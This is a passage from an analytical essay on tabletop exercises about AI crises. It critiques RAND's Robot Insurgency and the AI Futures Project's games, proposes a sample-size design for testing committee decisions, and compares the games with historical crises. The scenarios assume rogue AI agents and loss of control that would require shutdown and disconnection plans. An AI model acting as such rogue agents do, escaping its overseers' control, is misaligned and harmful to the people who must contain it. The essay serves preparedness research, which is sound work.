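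The experts' own choices changed when China seemed to want escalation, but the researchers found no effect from varying what the experts were told about the new weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. Each side of these comparisons had only about 24 teams, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Still, it would be worrying if a committee paid as little attention to evidence about an AI model's reliability.

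The same method could test Allison's models on an AI committee. Organisers could run the vote on Agent-4 many times, and tell half the committees that DeepCent is two months behind and the other half that it is a year behind. Suppose that in reality 40 per cent of the first group would pause and 60 per cent of the second. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, they would need this many committees in each group:

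7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

With 13 players on each committee, the experiment would need more than 2,400 people. That would be expensive, though RAND has run hundreds of games on other questions.

### Objections to the games

Some of the results follow from the premises the organisers choose. In Adler's game, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so it is not surprising that most of the group's games reach superintelligence. Early games also informed the story in *AI 2027*, which now supplies the opening of later games, so a later game that ends like the story is not independent evidence for it. RAND's researchers likewise decided that Robot Insurgency would be about loss of control, so the game could show how its players would respond to rogue agents, but not how likely such agents are.

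Many of the players also care about AI already. RAND invited some people because they had shown an interest in it, and the AI Futures Project's players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Players who worry about AI might slow down more readily than real officials would. It would be a bad sign if even they usually failed to stop the race under rules that gave them a fair chance to do so.

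But players are supposed to pursue their characters' goals, not their own. A researcher who thinks presidents always put winning first may race when he plays the president, and the game then measures his opinion of presidents. This problem is smaller when officials play jobs they know. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same game. The three European exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) did better, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France playing members of a cabinet.

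Organisers can reply that their aim is, as Girven says of RAND's, "not prediction but preparedness". They would need many realistic games to estimate how often committees would pause, but a single game can reveal a missing plan. The Robot Insurgency players found that they had no good list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, and no clear way to work with the companies that would have to switch off their machines. Officials can check whether those gaps exist in reality, however artificial the game was.

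This is a good defence, but it covers only some of what the exercises produce. Players also ask for new capabilities, which cost nothing in a game. In the biological scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the proposals included better disease surveillance, proliferation monitoring, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. A real government would have to choose between them. Organisers could make the lists more useful by giving players a budget.

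### Comparison with the historical cases

The games most closely resemble the missile crisis in how decision-makers handled blame. When ExComm wrongly blamed Moscow for the loss of Anderson's U-2, Kennedy did not strike back, and the players who looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible were similarly cautious. The lack of shutdown plans fits Allison's argument that leaders can use only what their organisations have prepared. The fragile agreements in Intelligence Rising resemble Szilard's difficulties in 1939.

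Unlike the four historical cases, some of the AI Futures Project's games end in world war, so games can add examples of how a decision might go wrong. But decisions probably go wrong more often in games than they would in reality, because organisers start with a severe crisis and often make it worse to give the players something to do.

Short games also don't give players the days that Kennedy's advisers had for reconsidering. An account of ExComm that ended after two hours would have shown the group leaning towards an air strike. Because RAND's players advise a president who isn't in the room, we can learn little from their meetings about how people defer to a leader.
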